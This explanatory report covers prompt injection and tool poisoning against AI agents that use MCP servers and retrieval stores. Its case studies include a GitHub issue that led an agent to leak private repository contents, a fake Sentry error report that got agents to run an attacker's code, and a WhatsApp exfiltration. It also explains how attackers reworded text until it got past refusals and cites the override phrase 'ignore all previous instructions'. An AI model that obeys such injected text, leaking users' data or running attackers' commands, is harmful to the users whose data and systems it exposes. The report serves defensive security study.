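# Security of AI agents with tools and retrieval: how one compromised component misuses broad permissions

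## How agents, tool servers and retrieval stores share authority

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software gives the model some text, the model outputs a request for an action such as reading a file or sending an email, and the software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as more text. A chatbot without tools does harm only through what people do with its answers, but an agent can delete records, publish documents and move money because its owners have given it the necessary accounts and keys. Its security therefore depends as much on its permissions as on the model's behaviour, and computer scientists were writing about permissions long before language models existed.

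An agent gets most of its abilities from tool servers, programs that let it take actions such as searching a code repository, querying a database or posting a message. It learns much of what it knows about its user's affairs from retrieval stores, which are searchable collections of documents or old emails. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools, and the industry has largely adopted it. By July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month, and the directory for Anthropic's Claude applications listed over 950 servers.

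An attacker who controls one of these components can do more than that component could alone, because the agent connects them. Text that arrives through one can trigger an action through another, so the harm depends largely on the permissions of the whole system.

### One request, from user to server and back

The user types into the host, the application that runs the agent and holds its connections, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. For each tool server, the host creates a client that connects only to that server. The client sends a `tools/list` message, and the server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the arguments the tool takes. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation, the host then combines the tools from all its servers into a single registry for the model. This puts the descriptions in the model's context,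 which is all the text the model receives at one step.

The model receives the question and the registry, and generates a request for the weather tool with New York as the location. The host intercepts this request, finds the server that offers the tool, and has the client send that server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments. The server runs its own code, often using its own credentials for an outside service, and returns the result, "72 degrees, partly cloudy." The host adds the result to the conversation, and the model then either answers the user or requests another tool.

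Since July 2026, Model Context Protocol messages have had no lasting session behind them. Each request carries its own protocol version, client identity and list of client capabilities (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server can therefore judge each call separately, but only by what the call contains. The standard fields of a `tools/call` message don't record which sentence in the context led the model to make the call, so the user's question and a line in a stranger's web page can produce identical calls.

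One principle in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specification is that servers should be unable to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The full history stays with the host. This keeps a weather server, for example, from reading a database server's data directly. But the specification also makes the host responsible for aggregating context across its clients, and that context contains the output of every server. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance document from the US National Security Agency, warns that servers with no direct connection to each other can still receive information that the client shares too freely.

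A person might catch a bad tool call before it goes out. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call and that clients show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. The protocol also makes authorization optional. The NSA found that many implementations omit authentication, and that those that include it often fail to distinguish permission to read from permission to write or delete.

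### How a vector store puts text in front of the model

A keyword search for "holiday allowance" misses a document that uses only the term "annual leave". A vector store, the most common kind of retrieval store for agents, avoids this problem by comparing meanings. Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model is trained to produce similar lists for passages with similar meanings. The store keeps each list with its passage.

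When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers, and the store looks for the passages whose lists lie closest. A usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q is the query's embedding and p is the passage's. The numerator multiplies their matching entries and adds the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. For example, with two-number embeddings, a query at (1, 0) scores 0.8 against a passage at (0.8, 0.6) and 0 against a passage at (0, 1). Large stores use an approximate index to avoid comparing the query with every passage. The software then takes the few best passages, say five, and the host pastes them into the context beside the user's question.

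The score measures only closeness of meaning, not who wrote a passage or whether that person is authorized to instruct the agent. Anyone who can get text into the store can therefore compete for a place in the agent's context, and can write the text to rank well. The search may also have broader permissions than the user. If a company builds one index over all its files and doesn't filter the results by user, a new employee's question may return the board's minutes. Filtering prevents this, but it doesn't exclude an outsider's email in the user's own inbox, which the user is allowed to read.

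### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

By this point the context holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, tool descriptions, tool results and retrieved passages. The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Hosts add role tags that label stretches of text as coming from the system, the user or a tool. These tags are meant to make the model follow the user's text and treat tool text only as information.

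Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries solved this by passing the command and the user's values to the database separately, so that the database never runs a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that language models have no equivalent because they only predict the next token from the tokens so far. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) agrees that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful but not a hard boundary.

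In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, and the model follows them. The attacker needs no access to the agent itself. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the screening system to approve it for interview. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early paper on the technique, describes a staged attack on a search application built on GPT-4. One instruction was in the middle of a full Wikipedia article, and a particular search query returned another.

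Researchers can measure how well a model separates instructions from data. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building this separation into a model's architecture, evaluates models on 9,160 pairs of an instruction and some data. The testers insert an unrelated instruction into one part or the other. A model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction when it appears in the instruction part and ignores it when it appears in the data.

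Behavioural tests can't show whether a model that obeys injected text has mistaken where the text came from or knows the source and obeys anyway. To distinguish the two, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained simple classifiers, or probes, to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the words were the same under every tag, the probes could learn only the tag's own effect. The researchers then took text that real users had written and relabelled it as tool output. In four models, the probes still put the probability of "user" between 76 and 88%, though it should have been near zero if the tags determined how the models represented the text's source. The user-like style of the text affected that representation more than the tag did.

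This confusion also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 framings for one fixed command to send out a secret file, planted them in web pages, and had an agent summarise the pages. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted) rose from 2% where the probes scored the command as least user-like to 70% where they scored it as most user-like. The probes covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the mechanism is plausible but unconfirmed in larger ones.

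However, recent models have become much better at resisting injection attacks. The Decoder reported that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios of a browser test. It also reported that in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, did as well or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained partly because its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

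Familiar attacks on a leading model now usually fail, but Ye and colleagues suspect that the model has only learned what attacks look like, not how to identify sources correctly. In their agent experiment, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one model. When they added forged text in the style of the model's private reasoning, success rose to between 56 and 70% on every model, including some from the GPT-5 family. Those models are older than Opus 5, and the result may not carry over to it. Designers still need to plan for injections before this is settled, because even at a 2% success rate, an attacker who sends the same email to ten thousand users would succeed about 200 times.

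### The confused deputy

The same kind of problem existed long before AI agents. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler kept in a system directory, SYSX, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on how people used the language to a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write files anywhere in that directory, which also held the billing records. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the billing information was lost.

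It is hard to say what the compiler did wrong. Refusing to write to any file outside the user's own directory would have removed a useful feature, and refusing every file in SYSX could have blocked users with legitimate access there. Checking for the billing file by name would have left every other sensitive file exposed. Hardy observes that the code was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the licence. He concludes that the compiler worked with authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the system that housed it, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given write.

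Security engineers call this kind of permission ambient authority. The system applies it to any request the program makes, and the program does not have to specify which permission it is relying on. According to a UT Austin lecture, the compiler's problem was too much ambient authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and authorizes its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without permission to write to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

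Least privilege, the principle that each component should have only the permissions its task requires, is a different and partial remedy. The compiler needed to write one statistics file but had permission to write to the whole directory. A narrower permission would have protected the billing records, but as Hardy hints, the user could still have named the statistics file and had the compiler overwrite it. Least privilege limits the damage a confused program can do without correcting the confusion. MCP lets a server apply the principle by listing only the tools that the caller's credentials permit.

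An agent is in the compiler's position with more masters. It holds the user's permissions over mail and files, its tool servers hold credentials of their own, and its context contains the words of strangers. Nik Kale, in SC Media's *After the identity fix*, imagines a user who asks for a summary of a PDF that contains hidden instructions. The agent changes a customer's email address to the attacker's and triggers a password reset. Every credential is valid and narrowly limited. The checks establish who is making the request, Kale points out, and none of them establishes whether anybody asked for it. (MCP's own documents also use "confused deputy" for a narrower fault, in which an attacker exploits a proxy server to get round a user's consent.)

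The Tymshare compiler that went wrong around 1977 could be repaired, because its two purposes were separate lines of code and each could take its own capability. A language model can't be repaired this way, because its purposes come from the text it is given. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that injection can make an agent do whatever an attacker with direct access to its tools could do. He also passes on a rule, from a discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should have its privileges reduced to that party's. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have no more power than a stranger. The rule is sound, but it restricts assistants that read mail and then act on it, and many people want such assistants.

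### Blast radius

The blast radius of a component is everything an attacker can read, change or send after compromising it. Data theft depends more on the combination of permissions than on any single one. In a March post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) cites Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, fetch the private data and send it out.

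Connecting a server to an agent can add more paths for data to leave than the server has by itself. In a hypothetical example, an agent can read 4 private sources and has 3 outbound channels, which are actions that can send data out, such as sending an email or opening a public code change. Data from any source can leave through any channel, so the agent has 4 × 3 = 12 paths. The user then connects a server with 2 sources and 1 channel, which has 2 paths by itself. The agent now has 6 sources and 4 channels, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 paths. Two separate agents that passed no text between them would have had 12 + 2 = 14.

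The other 10 paths combine old and new components, because data from the 4 old sources can now leave through the new channel, and data from the 2 new sources can leave through the 3 old channels. A review of the new server alone would have missed them. Removing one source from the enlarged agent eliminates 4 paths, while removing one channel eliminates 6. An agent with no outbound channel has no such paths, however much it can read. The count treats every path as equally bad, although a path from the payroll to a public web page is much worse than one from the lunch menu. It also omits damage that doesn't involve sending data, such as deleting files.

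An attacker can start from any of six components. The first is the content an agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a comment on some code, which the attacker can simply write. The model also reads tool descriptions, and Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) stress in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to MCP systems, that the protocol does not validate their wording. Malicious or faulty server code can misuse the data and credentials the server receives without influencing the model at all. A poisoned retrieval store returns the attacker's passage whenever a question is similar enough to it. Memory, the notes an agent saves in one session and reads in another, lets an instruction outlast the conversation that introduced it. Someone with a stolen credential, such as an access token, can call the service directly, without going through the agent, within the limits set by the credential's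 issuer.

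## A public GitHub issue that reached private repositories

The easiest way to attack an agent is through the content it reads, because the attacker only needs a place to write text that the agent will see. GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together, has many such places. Each project has its own repository, which the owner can make public or private. Anyone with an account can file an issue on a public repository to report a bug or suggest a feature. People propose code changes in pull requests, and anyone can see a pull request on a public repository, even if the owner never accepts it. GitHub also provides an official tool server that lets an agent read code and issues and open pull requests for its user.

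In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the Zurich security company Invariant Labs published *GitHub MCP Exploited*, which describes how a stranger could use these ordinary features to access an owner's private repositories.

### From the issue to the pull request

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a simple Pac-Man game and several private repositories containing personal projects and details about the user. They used GitHub's tool server to connect the account to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, which was then very new.

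They then filed an issue on the Pac-Man repository, as any stranger could have done. In it, they praised the project and complained that its author was not better known. To fix this, they proposed reading the introductory README file in each of the author's repositories, adding a section about the author to the Pac-Man README, and listing the author's other projects there. They also wrote that the author did not care about privacy. The issue was in plain English and visible to anyone who opened the page.

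The user only asked the agent to look at the open issues. The server returned them to the agent, including the attacker's text. The agent then read the private repositories, added what it found to the Pac-Man README, and opened a pull request on the public repository. Anyone could now read the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the attack. But Milanta and Beurer-Kellner note that many people choose "Always Allow". They published a single successful run, which shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would work. They also report that many off-the-shelf injection detectors missed the attack.

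Invariant Labs uses the term "toxic agent flow" for a harmful sequence of tool calls triggered by an indirect prompt injection. The harm comes from the sequence, since listing issues, reading a file and opening a pull request are each routine. Attacks through poisoned tool descriptions need a compromised tool, but this one worked with trustworthy tools. The server's code had no flaw, so Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem alone by patching the server.

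### The permission that did the damage

The attacker had no right to read the private repositories, but the agent did. GitHub describes its server as working across any repository the user can access, and the server used one credential that could read and write to both the public and private repositories. GitHub could check whether the account was allowed to read the private files and to open a pull request on the Pac-Man game, and it was allowed to do both. Neither check covered whether the contents of the private files could go into the public pull request.

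The damage came from letting the agent read private repositories and write to a public one in the same session, while it was also reading text from strangers. Either permission would have been fairly harmless without the other. With read access alone, the agent could have shown the user's salary only to the user. With only write access to the public repository, the attacker could have made the agent propose a bad README, but the owner would have rejected it.

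### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out can serve as a quick test for this kind of danger. The test is useful because a designer can apply it by listing what the agent can do, without predicting how an attacker might word an issue.

The demonstration needed all three ingredients to work. If the agent's credential had covered only the Pac-Man repository, the agent would have had nothing private to leak. If it had never read strangers' issues, it would not have received the instruction. If it had been unable to write anywhere public, the salary would have stayed in the conversation.

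Before this case, Willison had worried mainly about people who combined several tool servers, with one supplying private data, another supplying the attacker's text, and perhaps a third providing a way to send the data out. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, he observed that GitHub's server did all three by itself, so a user who had avoided mixing servers would still have been exposed. He admitted that he did not know the best fix and advised users to be very careful.

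The trifecta is a yes-or-no test, so it treats a student's homework and a company's payroll alike. It also gives no guidance on which ingredient to remove, and a useful coding assistant may need all of them. It covers only theft by an outsider, but an injected agent with no access to private data can still delete files, and an agent can publish private data without an attacker. Markovic (2026) reported such a leak in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*. It affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records.

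### Narrower credentials

The simplest remedy is to apply least privilege and give the agent a token that covers only the repositories the task requires. Suppose a programmer has one public repository and six private ones, and gives the agent a token for only the public one. The agent may still follow the instructions in the malicious issue, but GitHub will refuse its requests for the private files.

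A narrow token is also inconvenient. Invariant Labs calls token permissions rigid, and the programmer in this example would need another token to get help with private code. If one agent held both tokens, the original problem would return. Some tasks also need public and private repositories together, and a token for those tasks would give almost as much access as a broad one.

Making the server read-only closes the outbound channel only if nothing else in the system can write. In July 2026, Sasi Levi of the security company Noma described in *GitLost* an attack that closely repeated Invariant's, this time on GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs an agent automatically when something happens in a repository. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and body, could read the organisation's other repositories, and could post a comment in reply.

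Noma's researchers filed a public issue that looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automation assigned the issue, and the agent fetched the README files from a public and a private repository and posted the contents of both in a public comment. No user had to ask the agent for anything. According to MCP Directory's *GitLost*, the workflow used GitHub's own tool server with its read-only setting on. That setting did not prevent the leak, because the workflow had a separate tool for posting comments.

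### One repository per session

Invariant Labs proposed a rule that would limit an agent to one repository per session. A program outside the model could enforce it by comparing each repository call with the earlier ones and blocking the call if the owner or repository name differs.

In the Pac-Man case, the agent's first call listed the issues in the public repository. Its next call would have named a private repository with the same owner but a different name, so the program would have blocked it. The salary would never have entered the context, so the agent could not have leaked it. The rule would also have stopped the GitLost agent, which fetched files from two repositories. The rule does not depend on recognising an injection, so rewording the issue would not help the attacker.

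The rule also blocks a lot of legitimate work. A programmer may want to fix a bug in a shared library and then update the private application that uses it, ask which of their repositories still depend on an old package, or have the agent read a public project's documentation while working on private code. The rule blocks these tasks along with the attack because it checks only whether the agent switched repositories, not which way the information moved. Information-flow systems such as SAMOS draw finer distinctions by tracking where data came from.

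The rule would also miss some leaks. It covers only repository actions, so if the agent could also read the user's email, instructions in an issue could cause it to copy a message into a pull request on the same public repository. A search across the whole account might not name a repository, so it would need its own rule. Invariant Labs sells the product that enforces the policy, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* described such tools as an incomplete fix.

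### What GitHub changed

In August 2025 GitHub began scanning the inputs of tool calls that involve public repositories. If the hosted version of its server finds a secret, such as a password or an access key, it blocks the call by default and offers the user a link to proceed anyway. This helps prevent a serious kind of leak, because a stolen key can give an attacker access to other systems.

The feature would not have stopped the Pac-Man pull request. A scanner can recognise many keys by their fixed prefix and length, but a salary or a plan to move abroad has no such format. GitHub acknowledged that the feature "won't stop non-secret data leaks" and advised people to keep using tokens with the fewest permissions.

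A more relevant protection came in December 2025, when GitHub (2025) announced an optional lockdown mode. For public repositories, it passes on content only from people with push access, whom the owner allows to change the code directly. If an agent requests an issue by anyone else, the server returns an error. The server also removes outsiders' comments from discussions. The stranger who filed the Pac-Man issue had no push access, so lockdown mode should keep an issue like that from reaching the agent.

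The drawback is that a public issue tracker exists largely to collect reports from strangers. When someone proposed a filter of this kind in 2025, DevClass called it "interesting but crude" because it would discard many useful contributions. A maintainer can't use lockdown mode for an agent that sorts incoming bug reports.

Two other changes from December are less restrictive. GitHub's server now removes invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests by default. This helps against instructions that a human reader wouldn't see, but the Pac-Man issue was in plain view. Users can also choose individual tools, and an agent with only the tools for reading files and issues can't open a pull request. GitHub added this option partly to save context space, since it found that loading three to ten popular tools instead of the default sets reduced the space tools took up by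 about 60 to 90%.

Lockdown mode has also had faults. In April 2026 the GitHub contributor kerobbi (2026) explained that the tokens that workflows commonly use often lacked permission to look up who had push access. The lookup returned an empty list without an error, so the server treated every author as an outsider and blocked everything. This failure was safe, but it made lockdown mode useless for those workflows.

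Another fault was closer to the confused deputy. It affected the server's lockdown checks, which are meant to keep an agent from misusing its authority. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* describes how, when several people shared one server over the web, the server ran every user's checks with the credentials of whoever had connected first.

### A fake error report that ran code

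In June 2026 another security company showed a related attack on Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. When a web page crashes in a visitor's browser, a script on the page sends Sentry a report using a key called a DSN. The key is visible in the page's source code, and Sentry documents this as safe because the key only lets people send reports, not read them. But anyone can copy the key and send a report of a crash that never happened.

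Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack that uses a fake error report in Sentry. The attacker formats the report so that, when Sentry's tool server returns it, part of the text looks like Sentry's own advice on resolving the error. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues, the agent follows the planted advice and runs a software package that the attacker controls, with all the developer's privileges. The attacker can then reach cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories.

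Tenet found 2,388 organisations with keys that an attacker could use this way, and saw more than 100 agents act on its planted errors in controlled tests. These organisations would accept a fake report, but the count doesn't measure how many have developers who let agents read those reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* gives Tenet's success rate as 85% across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data.

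All three parts of the trifecta were present, but they were distributed differently than in the GitHub case. Sentry's server supplied only the untrusted text. The private data was on the developer's machine, and the agent could send it out by running commands there. Limiting the agent's access to Sentry would have made no difference, because the attack only needed the agent to read error reports. The damage came from the agent's permission to run any program on a machine full of credentials. Running the agent in an isolated environment with restricted internet access and no valuable keys would have left the attacker with much less to steal.

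Tenet told Sentry about the attack on June 3. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry agreed that the problem was real but called it "technically not defensible" and made no fundamental fix. It only added a filter for one string of attack text, which an attacker can presumably get past by changing the text. But Sentry's problem is harder than GitHub's. GitHub can check whether an issue's author has push access, while Sentry has to accept reports from anonymous visitors' browsers, and a false report arrives with the same key as a real one.

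Tenet concluded that the attack could now be caught only in the agent as it runs. This conclusion suits Tenet's business, which is securing agents, and leaves out how much a developer can gain by keeping credentials off the machine. But Tenet is right that a fix in Sentry alone would leave the same opening in support tickets and every other source that strangers can write to.

### How newer models fare

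The Pac-Man issue as written would probably fail against a leading model today, because the successors to Claude 4 Opus resist most familiar injections. The 2026 attacks succeeded because the researchers adapted them. In GitLost, GitHub had guardrails against the leak, but Levi kept varying the issue until adding one linking word made the model reframe its answer instead of refusing.

Tenet later automated this kind of search. SecurityWeek reports that in a laboratory test, the company had one AI agent devise an attack on another, and each refusal gave clues about the wording the target would accept. In a related attack, a false report fooled Seer, Sentry's AI agent. Seer adopted the attacker's fix and passed it to a coding agent that trusted Seer's advice.

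An attacker often can't see when the target agent refuses. But many agents run on models that anyone can use, so the attacker can refine an attack on a private copy of the same setup and file the public issue only once it works. A low success rate in a test with fixed attacks therefore gives limited assurance about an attacker who can keep trying.

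## MCPTox: hidden instructions in tool descriptions

The attacks through GitHub and Sentry worked only after the agent fetched the attacker's text. The host, however, puts tool descriptions in the model's context before the agent calls any tool. Whoever runs the server writes those descriptions. An attacker can hide instructions in one, and the model will read them even if the agent never calls the tool.

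Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) named this attack tool poisoning. It is a form of indirect prompt injection that bypasses two protections in MCP's design. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains that a poisoned description can change the agent's behaviour before there is any tool call for the user to approve. It can also bypass the separation between servers by leading the model to carry data and commands from one to another.

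### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack in which a legitimate server carried out all the harmful actions. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer connected an agent in Cursor, a code editor, to an ordinary tool server for reading and sending the user's WhatsApp messages. They also connected it to their own malicious server, which offered a single tool for fetching a fact of the day.

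The fact tool's description instructed the model to send WhatsApp messages to a different phone number and include the user's earlier chats, presenting both as technical requirements for delivery. When the user asked the agent to send a message, the agent called the WhatsApp server's sending tool with the attacker's number and the chat history, without ever calling the fact tool.

The malicious server didn't need its own access to WhatsApp, because the WhatsApp server already had permission to read chats and send messages and received a valid request from the user's own agent. Encryption gave no protection because the agent was already reading the messages on the user's behalf. Isolating the malicious server wouldn't have helped either, because the attack didn't depend on its code. Counting paths from private sources to outbound channels would also miss the danger, because the malicious server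 added only an attacker's text to an agent that already had such a path.

Cursor asked the user to approve the message. The dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The stolen chats were in the same field, but the user would have had to scroll right to see them, and the dialog hid its scrollbar. The fact tool's description had been harmless when the user approved it, but the server changed it at the second launch. A host can prevent this by pinning the approved version.

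Beurer-Kellner and Fischer then tried the attack without a malicious server, by sending the target a WhatsApp message that contained the instructions. The wording from the tool description failed, and the agent leaked the user's contacts only after they rewrote the instructions to look like part of the WhatsApp server's output. They suspected that models give tool descriptions more weight than tool results, perhaps because models are trained to rank instructions by source. They didn't report how often either attack worked.

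### What MCPTox measured

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large measurement of tool poisoning. Wang and colleagues collected 45 live servers with 353 real tools and used language models to help write poisoned tools for each server. They then checked by hand that a genuine tool on the server could carry out each attack. The final version, published in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI in March 2026, gives a total of 1,348 test cases, but its counts for the separate attack types add up to 1,497.

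They tested three types of attack:

- **Imitating a common tool.** The poisoned tool offers something ordinary, such as the current time, and its description makes reading a private key a precondition. A request for the time triggers the attack.
- **Posing as a background process.** The poisoned tool claims to be something like a security check, and its description sets a rule for other tools. A request to create a file then leads the agent to read the private key first.
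- **Altering an argument.** The agent calls the tool that the user's request needs, but the poisoned description changes a detail, such as the recipient of an email. The WhatsApp attack worked this way.

MCPTox put each poisoned description in the model's system prompt alongside the server's genuine tools, gave the model an ordinary request, and recorded the tool calls it generated. An attack succeeded if the model called a genuine tool to do what the attacker wanted. If the model called the poisoned tool, the attack counted as a failure because it was no longer stealthy. These calls made up 18.9% of failed attacks and could still be dangerous in practice. MCPTox excluded invalid outputs when calculating the success rate. The servers were real, but the test ended once the model generated a call, so the results measure how often a model requests a harmful action, not how often the harm occurs.

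The researchers tested 20 agents built on 16 models, four of which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The average attack success rate was 36.5%. It was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9% and Microsoft's Phi-4 at 70.2%. Attacks that altered an argument in a tool call succeeded most often, at 46.7%, probably because the resulting call looks almost exactly like the one the user wanted. Attacks that posed as a background process succeeded least often, at 26.7%.

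Models rarely recognised the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the hidden instruction and carried on with the user's request.

### Whether better models are easier to attack

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions. Their best evidence comes from Qwen3, a family of models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Turning reasoning on raised the attack success rate against the 32-billion-parameter version from 23.7% to 58.5%.

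The evidence on model size is weaker. With reasoning on, the rates for the Qwen3 models with 8, 14, 32 and 235 billion parameters were 41.8, 27.1, 58.5 and 50.6%, so they did not rise steadily with size. Some of the low rates may also reflect incompetence. An attack that says "before any file operation, do this" requires the model to remember a condition and apply it later. A model that can't do this is safe from the attack, but it will also fail at legitimate tasks with the same structure.

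### Why older attacks scored near zero

InjecAgent, an earlier test, hides instructions in the results that tools return. Wang and colleagues moved its attack text into tool descriptions and tried it on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning on and never with it off. On the same model, the attacks written for MCPTox succeeded 41.8% of the time with reasoning on and 14.0% with it off.

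Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to where the text appears and what it contains. A tool result is the newest text in the context when the model chooses its next step, so a bare command there stands out. A tool description is one of many the model received before the user's request, and a bare command in it has no apparent connection to what the user wants. The MCPTox descriptions supply that connection by stating when the action applies and giving a plausible reason for it. Stock injection phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions", added only 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points to the average.

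The comparison covers one small model, so other models might follow the older commands more often. But Invariant Labs had a similar problem in reverse, when wording that worked in a tool description failed in a message. A model's score on injections in tool results is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle poisoned descriptions.

### Three more benchmarks

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 attacks across the stages of a tool call. At the planning stage, a malicious tool can copy a trusted tool's name, advertise itself as the best choice or carry instructions in its description. At invocation, it can request an argument it doesn't need. In its response, it can pose as the user, report a false error with harmful instructions for fixing it, or direct the agent to another malicious tool. A legitimate tool can also return a document an attacker has poisoned.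 Seven of the 12 attacks combine several of these methods.

The average success rate was 40.35% across 2,000 attack instances and ten models. Requests for unnecessary arguments succeeded most often, at 76.5%, but in the paper's examples the argument was only the language model's name, which is much less sensitive than a private key. Instructions in tool descriptions succeeded 20.21% of the time.

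The differences between models were larger. GPT-5 followed 48.85% of the injected descriptions but only 0.33% of the responses that impersonated the user, while GPT-4o-mini followed 2.62% of the descriptions and 91.80% of the responses. Invariant Labs' suspicion that models give more weight to descriptions than to responses therefore seems right for only some models.

*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on longer, multi-step tasks in areas such as financial analysis and web search. Across 245 cases covering 20 attack types, attack success rates ranged from 29.80 to 48.16%. Poisoned descriptions that redirected the agent to another tool succeeded 70.63% of the time, while other kinds of tool poisoning averaged 19.05%. Adding a safety warning to the user's request reduced the overall success rate by only about one percentage point, which was not statistically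 significant.

In the same study, models that completed more tasks tended to resist fewer attacks, with a correlation of −0.57. This agrees with the MCPTox finding on capability. But even the best model completed only 21.22% of its tasks under attack, so the correlation may not hold for agents that usually succeed.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) report the highest attack success rates in *When the Manual Lies*, published in May. They ran 32 poisoned tools five times each on eight models in an isolated environment, then looked for physical evidence of success, such as a new file or a server log entry. The rates ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. The agents usually completed the user's task as well, so the user would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

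Attacks using altered versions of familiar tools succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 82.8% for attacks using newly added tools. Liu and colleagues think models scrutinise familiar tools less. But the researchers also disguised the instructions differently, as routine maintenance in the familiar tools and as a requirement of the service in the new ones, so the wording may explain part of the gap.

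A filter based on LlamaGuard, a model that screens text for harmful content, reduced the rate for GPT-4o only to 84.4% and didn't reduce it at all for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some DeepSeek and Claude models detected the damage afterwards and repaired it, for example by restoring a deleted file. Such repairs help against sabotage, but they can't undo the leak of a private key.

### Why the rates can't be compared

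These benchmarks give very different results even for the same model. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 89.7% of the time in tests by Liu and colleagues and 31.43% of the time in tests by Zong and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini followed poisoned descriptions 61.8% of the time in MCPTox but 2.62% of the time in MCP Security Bench. The studies gave the attacker different powers and counted different events as success.

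| Benchmark | What the attacker can change | What counts as success | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, MCPTox | Tool descriptions | The model generates a harmful call to a genuine tool | 36.5% on average |
| Zhang and colleagues, MCP Security Bench | Tool names, descriptions, arguments and responses, and retrieved documents | A check of the agent's workspace shows that the attacker's goal was met | 40.35% on average |
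| Zong and colleagues, MCP-SafetyBench | The server, the host or the user's input | An automatic check finds signs of the attack in the record of the run | 29.80 to 48.16%, by model |
| Liu and colleagues, *When the Manual Lies* | Tool descriptions | The attack leaves physical evidence in the test environment | 72.3 to 99.7%, by model |

Liu and colleagues reported the highest success rates even though their definition of success was stricter and required physical evidence. The choice of attacks probably affects the rates more than the definition does. A benchmark with 32 carefully written attacks can produce a higher success rate than one with more than a thousand that a language model helped write, but the higher rate doesn't show that agents are less safe.

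The host application also affects whether an attack succeeds. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) compares the same attacks in seven hosts. In a test of whether a poisoned tool could get the agent to read sensitive files, Claude Desktop refused, while the attack partly succeeded in Gemini CLI and Claude Code. Attack success rates are therefore more useful for comparing models or attacks within one study than for estimating the risk to a particular deployment.

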